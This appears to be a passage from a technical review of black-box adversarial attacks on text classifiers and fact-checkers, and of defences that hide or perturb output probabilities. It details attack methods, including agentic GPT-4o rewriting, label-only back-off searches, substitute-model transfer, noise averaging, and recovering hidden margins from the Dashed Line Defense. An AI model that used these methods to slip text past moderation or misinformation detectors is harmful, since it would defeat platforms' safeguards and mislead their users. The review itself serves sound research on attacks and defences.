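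Ranking the words more carefully was also not worth the extra queries. Fazla and colleagues tried LIME, which estimates each word's influence by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Against BERT on fact-checking, LIME raised the BODEGA score from 0.78 to 0.80 but increased the queries from 733 to 5,520. On rumours, it needed nearly three times as many queries and succeeded less often.

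The automatic scores are a poor measure of whether the rewrites are usable. In a 2024 competition, human judges read a sample of BeamAttack's fact-checking rewrites, nearly all aimed at an adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier. They found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. Yet on that task and classifier, BeamAttack had a success rate of 100%, a semantic similarity of 0.84 and a character similarity of 0.97. If the sample is representative, the success rate falls to about 7% when only rewrites that preserve the original meaning are counted.

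One of the failures changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants." The masked language model suggests words that fit the context, whatever the original word meant, and the search picks the one that changes the probabilities most. Across its successful rewrites, BeamAttack inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times. Trained paraphrasers learned to insert stock phrases for much the same reason. Allowing more queries gives a guided search more chances to find words that change the classifier's decision and still score as similar to the original when the meaning has changed.

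### Agents that see only the decision

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of a language-model attack that works without output probabilities. The target systems look up evidence for a claim and then judge it true or false. The attacker sees only this verdict and may submit up to ten rewrites per claim.

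The attack uses two agents, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim, and the other uses the failed attempts to revise the first agent's instructions. A rewrite counts as a success if the target misclassifies it, it meets two similarity thresholds, and it passes both a check by GPT-4o that the core claim is unchanged and a check that the text is coherent.

Bethany and colleagues varied how much of this history the revising agent could see. They attacked four systems using political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One of them, ClaimBuster, is older and searches for evidence by matching words, while the other three use web search and language models.

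| What the revising agent sees | ICL | Verifact | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions never change | 20.1% | 35.9% | 14.6% | 95.0% |
| Latest attempt only | 25.0% | 39.6% | 18.1% | 93.1% |
| All previous attempts | 30.4% | 40.3% | 20.0% | 97.0% |

Against the three newer systems, seeing all previous attempts added 4 to 10 points. Against ClaimBuster, the agent that saw only the latest attempt did slightly worse than fixed instructions, although Bethany and colleagues write that more history consistently helped. They ran each experiment once, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

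Their margins of error also look slightly too small. The margins are based on 500 claims, but most of the success rates don't correspond to a whole number of claims out of 500, so the rates probably cover only the claims that each system originally judged correctly.

The gain from history shows that an attack can improve without probabilities, but the improvement may not come from learning about the target. The revising agent can't tell from the target's decisions which failed attempt came closest to succeeding. The attacker's own checks return more detail, including similarity scores, which the agent can use to make more of its rewrites valid. These checks could also save queries, because the published algorithm submits every rewrite to the target, even one that has already failed a similarity check.

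All versions of the attack received the same kind of feedback from the target, so the experiment doesn't measure what probabilities would have added. Their effect would be easy to test, since the revising agent receives its history as text, which could include probabilities. The agent would have at most nine failed attempts to learn from.

Bethany and colleagues also ran four word-level attacks, which succeeded against the newer systems on at most 3.9% of the claims. These attacks need probabilities, which the targets didn't provide, so they searched against a substitute RoBERTa classifier. The sentence-level attack, including the version with fixed instructions, queried the real targets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sentence-level rewriting from the advantage of that access.

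No one read the successful rewrites to see whether they kept their label. Bethany and colleagues found that these rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Such words can change a claim's meaning. For example, a senator who never took a bribe may still have reportedly taken one. The GPT-4o check is supposed to catch such changes, but GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites.

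The added complexity does seem to help the attacks succeed. When Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify each rewrite before the target classified it, the success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL and from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact. An attacker who knew about the simplifier could test rewrites against the target with the simplifier in place, and might recover some of that loss.

Like the agentic attack, *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) used a language model to rewrite claims and received only true-or-false labels. Its average success rate was 46.9% against two academic misinformation detectors and two public services. This is close to TREPAT-full's 44.4% on fact-checking against BERT, but the two attacks had different targets and checks on meaning, so the similar rates don't show that attacks work as well with labels as with probabilities.

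## What happens when probabilities are withheld or disturbed

An operator who thinks probabilities help attackers can stop returning them or return misleading ones. Either change also tests how much an attack relies on the probabilities, because one that depends on them should become much less effective. Most published tests use attacks that swap single words, and two of the newest defences have been tested only against attacks on images, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks that rewrite sentences.

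### Who gets to see probabilities

Moraffah and Liu (2024) called probability feedback the most common black-box setting. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) say instead that realistic targets often return only a label and allow few queries. Both can be right, because how much access a target gives depends on who the attacker is.

Classification services often give customers scores. In 2025, OpenAI's moderation service returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content, and Amazon Comprehend returned one for each sentiment. Moderation scores need not add up to one, since a text can be both hateful and violent, but an attacker can still see when a rewrite lowers a score. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety instead returned a severity level, with four possible values by default. This is an intermediate case, because the attacker learns something only when a rewrite changes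 the level.

An attacker who posts on a social network or sends spam usually learns only whether the text got through. Even if the platform uses a service that returns probabilities, only the platform receives them.

### Working back from a misclassified text

A label alone doesn't show which failed rewrite came closest to changing the classifier's decision. Many label-only word attacks therefore start by replacing words with synonyms until the label changes, however much this damages the text. They then work back toward the original text while keeping the wrong label.

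Suppose the attack has changed the earlier film review to "The storyline is skinny, but the performing makes it worth watching", and the classifier now predicts negative. The attack then restores the original words one at a time, querying the classifier after each change. Restoring "plot" leaves the label negative, so the attack keeps it. Restoring "thin" returns the label to positive, so the attack switches back to "skinny". Restoring "acting" and "seeing" leaves the label negative. After four queries, the text reads "The plot is skinny, but the acting makes it worth seeing", with one changed word instead of four.

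The attacker learned from each of those replies whether a particular change was necessary. HQA-Attack then looks for better synonyms for the words it could not restore.

A paraphrase with a new structure has no list of replaced words for an attacker to put back. TREPAT comes close to providing one by splitting a rephrasing into separate changes. Using only the classifier's labels, an attacker could submit whole rephrasings until one is misclassified, then split it into its changes and undo them one at a time.

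### What label-only attacks achieve with 1,000 queries

OASIS runs three existing label-only attacks in sequence, because different attacks succeed on different texts. The three share a limit of 1,000 queries per text, the same limit as the S2B2-Attack's. OASIS's developers chose the sequence once, using 100 film reviews and a local BERT classifier, and then applied it everywhere. HQA-Attack runs first. If it fails, VIWHard runs next, picking important words with a model trained on a local substitute. If that also fails, the last attack is TextHacker, which learns from its own past edits which words matter.

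Under the fairly strict checks, an attack may change at most 10% of the words, and the result must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. The table gives success rates against DistilBERT and against Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba that was tested both after fine-tuning for the task and with prompting alone. Yahoo is a set of questions on ten topics.

| Classifier | Attack | SST-2 | AG's News | Yahoo | Yelp |
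|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | HQA-Attack | 43.8% | 32.5% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| DistilBERT | GSWSE, then TextFooler | 42.1% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 18.4% |
| DistilBERT | OASIS | 44.8% | 36.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | HQA-Attack | 37.5% | 40.4% | 55.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | GSWSE, then TextFooler | 41.6% | 37.1% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | OASIS | 42.0% | 41.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |
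| Qwen2.5, prompted | HQA-Attack | 18.5% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | GSWSE, then TextFooler | 31.5% | 29.4% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | OASIS | 48.7% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 40.1% |

Withholding probabilities doesn't stop word-level attacks. It doesn't protect a prompted language model either, although HQA-Attack does badly against such models. Most of OASIS's success against the prompted Qwen2.5 probably comes from VIWHard, which succeeds on 36% to 45% of the texts by itself.

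In these experiments, the rows that run TextFooler after another attack come closest to a comparison with probability feedback, but they are largely inconclusive. Chen and colleagues list this combination among their label-only baselines, yet they also class TextFooler with the attacks that use confidence scores, and they don't explain how they ran it. If TextFooler did receive probabilities, they helped little on long texts. Against DistilBERT, the combination succeeded on 18.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 73.9% for HQA-Attack. TextFooler needs many queries on long texts, and here it could use only those that the preceding attack had left from a budget of 1,000.

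Another of their tests suggests how much the division of the query budget matters. Running VIWHard and then HQA-Attack against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 succeeded on only 27.3% of the Yahoo questions, compared with 55.8% for HQA-Attack alone. Presumably VIWHard had used up most of the queries before HQA-Attack started.

The experiments report the limit of 1,000 queries but not the average number used, so it is unclear whether successful label-only attacks need more queries than successful attacks that use probabilities. The experiments also measure meaning only with an automatic similarity score, and one rewrite that passed begins with the ungrammatical "coldly are now two signs that m. night shyamalan".

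### Borrowing another classifier's probabilities

An attacker who can't see the victim's probabilities can use those of a similar classifier. Some of MAYA's rewrites that fooled one classifier also fooled another. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for this kind of transfer. It swaps words, and guides the search with a weighted group of substitute classifiers that the attacker runs locally.

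For a candidate $x'$ with correct class $y$, the search lowers

$$\delta(x') = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \Big( p^{(n)}_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} p^{(n)}_i(x') \Big)$$

where $p^{(n)}$ are the probabilities from the $n$-th substitute and $w_n$ is its weight. The attacker would like to give the most weight to the substitutes that behave most like the victim, but has no replies from the victim to find out which they are. SEP-Attack instead draws many random sets of weights and keeps a varied selection, so that at least some of them may suit the victim.

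For each set of weights, the attack ranks the words by how much deleting them lowers $\delta$, and replaces them with the synonyms that lower $\delta$ most. It deliberately changes more words than the limit allows, then restores original words one at a time, always choosing the restoration that leaves $\delta$ lowest, until the text is within the limit. The initial ranking is unreliable because deleting a word alters the context of all the others, and changing extra words at first lets the attack correct the ranking.

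The last step is to choose which candidates to send to the victim. A text may fool the substitutes only because of a quirk they share, in which case slightly different texts would not fool them. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer candidates whose neighbours also have low $\delta$. The attack succeeds if any of the chosen texts fools the victim. They tested it on four datasets and on services from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, and report higher success rates than earlier transfer attacks.

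No defence on the victim's side can disturb this search, because the victim isn't involved until the end. The same approach could work for sentences, with MAYA or a trained paraphraser running entirely against substitute classifiers. If the operator hid the victim's probabilities, the attacker would then lose only the advantage of searching against the victim itself rather than a similar classifier.

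### Random noise inside the classifier

The operator can also keep returning probabilities but make them less reliable. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* presents a defence called AdvFooler. A BERT classifier passes a text through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. AdvFooler adds a little random noise to the numbers at every layer and changes the noise for every query. It needs no retraining, and classification took only 2.6% longer. The operator raises the noise as far as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary texts by more than one percentage point.

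Word-level attacks rank words by how far a change lowers the correct class's score, $I(x') = f_y(x) - f_y(x')$. When the noise is small, the attacker sees instead a random number that is approximately

$$\mathcal{N}\Big(I(x'),\ \nu\big(\|g(x)\|^2 + \|g(x')\|^2\big)\Big)$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the noise and $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer that receives it. (The printed theorem omits the squares, but the derivation requires them.) The average is right, but any single reading may be off. For one news text, the most important word appeared to be "Yesterday" instead of "Airlines".

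MAYA keeps whichever candidate lowers confidence most, so it faces the same problem, mainly when candidates have similar probabilities. The two close rewrites in the earlier discussion of MAYA had probabilities of 0.81 and 0.83. If the noise in each reply has a standard deviation of 0.03, MAYA will keep the wrong one about 32% of the time. The same noise would almost never reverse the order of rewrites at 0.93 and 0.55.

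The table shows success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries in parentheses. TextBugger is a word-level attack that also introduces misspellings. The study tested MAYA only on AG's News.

| Attack | AG's News, no defence | AG's News, AdvFooler | IMDB, no defence | IMDB, AdvFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 60.9% (317) | 45.9% (701) | 87.2% (439) | 47.3% (2,759) |
| TextBugger | 62.6% (352) | 45.9% (819) | 90.1% (500) | 53.4% (3,261) |
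| BERT-Attack | 50.6% (338) | 42.9% (753) | 90.4% (367) | 55.8% (2,645) |
| MAYA | 94.8% (173) | 77.5% (199) | not tested | not tested |

MAYA's success rate falls by 17 percentage points but stays above 75%, with hardly any more queries. The most effective of the six defences tested against it makes unusual texts more like those the classifier was trained on, but MAYA still succeeded on 70.2% of texts. The study doesn't report whether anyone resubmitted MAYA's successful rewrites, and a randomised classifier may have misclassified some of them once by chance.

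Randomising the classifier gives some protection even when it doesn't mislead the search. The researchers also ran HotFlip, a white-box attack that chooses changes from the classifier's gradients and doesn't need its replies. HotFlip succeeded on 60.0% of the AG's News texts against the plain BERT model. When it chose its changes using the plain model but had to fool the randomised one, its success rate was 48.5%. When it also had to choose its changes using the randomised model, the rate was 34.2%. Nearly half of the total drop therefore occurred without any disturbance to the search, and on IMDB the share was more than two-thirds. The researchers suggest that randomness smooths the classifier's decisions, which would make an attack less likely to succeed with texts that only just fool the classifier.

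Such noise might barely affect the S2B2-Attack, because its gradient estimate is already so noisy. If the defence added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every loss, the standard deviation of each coordinate of the estimate in the earlier example would rise only from 0.78 to 0.79.

### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can send the same text several times and average the returned probabilities. For the rewrites at 0.81 and 0.83, averaging ten replies each would reduce the chance of choosing the wrong one from 32% to about 7%. This requires ten times as many queries, and any operator who keeps a query history should easily spot the repeated texts.

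The AdvFooler paper tested averaging with the original query limit and with ten times as many queries. The table gives the share of texts that BERT still classified correctly after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | AdvFooler | Averaging, same limit | Averaging, tenfold limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
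| AG's News, TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |

Under the same query limit, averaging makes the attack less effective, because the attack runs out of queries. With ten times as many queries, averaging undoes about two-thirds of AdvFooler's protection on AG's News, but only 11% to 21% on IMDB. The study's table of these results gives 40.7% instead of 49.1% for TextFooler on IMDB, which is probably a copying error, because 40.7% is the figure for BERT-Attack in the main results. If 40.7% were correct, averaging would have achieved nothing there.

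Ignoring the probabilities and using only labels did not get around the noise. A label-only word attack succeeded on 38.1% of the texts against the plain classifier, but on only 15.4% with the weakest noise tested and 5.7% with the strongest. A rewrite counted as a success only if the classifier got it wrong in most of five attempts. Label-only attacks work back to the point where the label is about to change, and there a little noise can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The attack accepts a text after one such wrong answer, and the text then fails the repeated test. An attacker who confirmed each label with a few more queries, or stopped a little earlier, would probably do better.

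### Replies designed to mislead

Averaging the probabilities from repeated queries works against random noise because the errors cancel out. A defence can prevent this by always returning the same altered probabilities for the same text. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, propose a defence of this kind that alters the probabilities after the classifier produces them and never changes the predicted label. They tested it only on images.

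An older defence of this kind divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the order within each one, so that a better candidate looks worse. The attacker can get around this by reversing the search. Against one image classifier, doing so cut the defended classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.4% to 22.2%. The Dashed Line Defense therefore reverses the order for some margins and keeps it for others.

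Let $m$ be the true margin, $\tau$ the length of an interval, $b$ the start of the interval that contains $m$, and $h$ a number between 0 and 1. The classifier reports one of two values:

$$m_{\text{upper}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(m - b), \qquad m_{\text{lower}} = b + h\tau - h(m - b)$$

A smaller true margin gives a smaller reported margin on the upper branch but a larger one on the lower branch. The two branches alternate in narrow strips, so which one applies depends on where $m$ lies in the interval. Fu and colleagues use $\tau = 6$, $h = 0.3$ and strips 2% of an interval wide. With these settings, the results for the film review and its two rewrites would be as follows.

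| Text | True probability of positive | True margin | Branch | Reported margin | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.97 | 3.48 | Upper | 4.23 | 0.99 |
| First rewrite | 0.93 | 2.59 | Lower | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| Second rewrite | 0.55 | 0.20 | Lower | 1.74 | 0.85 |

An attacker would now continue from the first rewrite, although the second is far closer to changing the label.

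In the experiments, an attack with 2,500 queries per image reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 100% to 1.6%, and a defended one's to 72.3%. The most successful attempt to get around the defence used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum, and reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 60.9%. But the same attack only reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 58.1%, so this result is poor evidence of how well the defence would resist a stronger attack.

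An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can do better by recovering every true margin from the reported values, with no extra queries. Within an interval, the upper branch always reports more than $b + h\tau$ and the lower branch never does, apart from a tie at the very start, so the attacker can tell which branch produced a value. For the film review, the dividing line is 1.8. The first rewrite's reported value of 1.02 is below it, so its true margin is (1.8 − 1.02)/0.3, or about 2.6. None of the attacks in the experiments uses this method. If the operator kept $\tau$ and $h$ secret, the attacker would have to estimate them.

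The theoretical guarantee also suits images better than sentences. Fu and colleagues show that a simple attack on a randomised version of the defence succeeds with a probability of at most $p^{\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$, where $p$ is the chance of the upper branch and $\epsilon$ is the most that one step can move the margin. With $p = 0.5$, this bound is about 0.05% for steps of up to 0.5 and 50% for steps of up to 3. For steps of up to 6 it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A paraphrase can easily move the margin by 3. The proof also requires an initial margin of at least 6, which with two classes means a probability above 0.997, and the film review's margin is only 3.48.

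### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also tested their defence only on images. It targets the direction that an attacker works out from many replies. If $f$ is the true margin between the two most probable classes and $\tilde f$ is the margin the attacker sees, the defence looks for altered probabilities $\tilde y$ that

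$$\text{minimise}\ \ \langle \nabla_x f(x),\ \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \rangle \quad \text{subject to}\ \ \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \leq \xi$$

where $\hat y$ are the true probabilities and $\xi$ limits the total change. A low inner product means that following the visible gradient does little to lower the true margin. The defence can't solve this exactly, because the altered probabilities appear on both sides of the problem, so it uses an approximation based on the classifier's own gradients. The predicted label stays the same.

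With up to 1,000 queries per image, a defence reduced the success rate of one strong attack on a small image classifier from 99.4% to 30.7%. On a larger classifier, the rate fell from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an older defence reduced it further, to 26.7%. Averaging ten replies to each query lowered the attack's success rate to 24.0%, as expected, because the defence isn't random and the nine repeated replies add no information. An attack that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck succeeded on 30.1% of images.

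It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to text. With only two classes, as in most sentiment tasks, the visible gradient has the same direction as the true one under the approximation, for any valid pair of probabilities. The defence can then shrink the gradient by reporting more confidence than the classifier has, but it can't change the gradient's direction. The method also relies on gradients with respect to the input, and a sentence-level attack doesn't change the input in small steps. The S2B2-Attack estimates a direction in the latent space of its own generator, which the defender doesn't have.

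### What honest users lose

Legitimate users also rely on a classifier's probabilities. A moderation team might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a person. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that predictions with a probability of 0.80 are correct about 80% of the time. If the operator returns only labels, the team can't tell doubtful cases from clear ones.

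Noise does these users relatively little harm. In the AdvFooler paper's tests, it narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.9% to 2.3% on AG's News and widened it from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB. But the same post can get a different score each time, so one near the removal threshold may be removed one day and pass the next.

Deliberately misleading replies change the probabilities more. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gradient confusion changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, twice as much as the older defence. This exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimisation. In a task with two classes, a total change of 0.58 would turn a probability of 0.97 into 0.68.

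The Dashed Line Defense makes it harder to tell which texts a human should review. With the published settings and two classes, any text with a true probability barely above 0.5 gets a reported probability of about 0.86, while some texts with true probabilities above 0.997 are reported at about 0.51. The moderation team would still see the classifier's original label on every post, but would send many of the wrong posts for review. The operator could give trusted customers the true probabilities, as long as attackers cannot become trusted customers.
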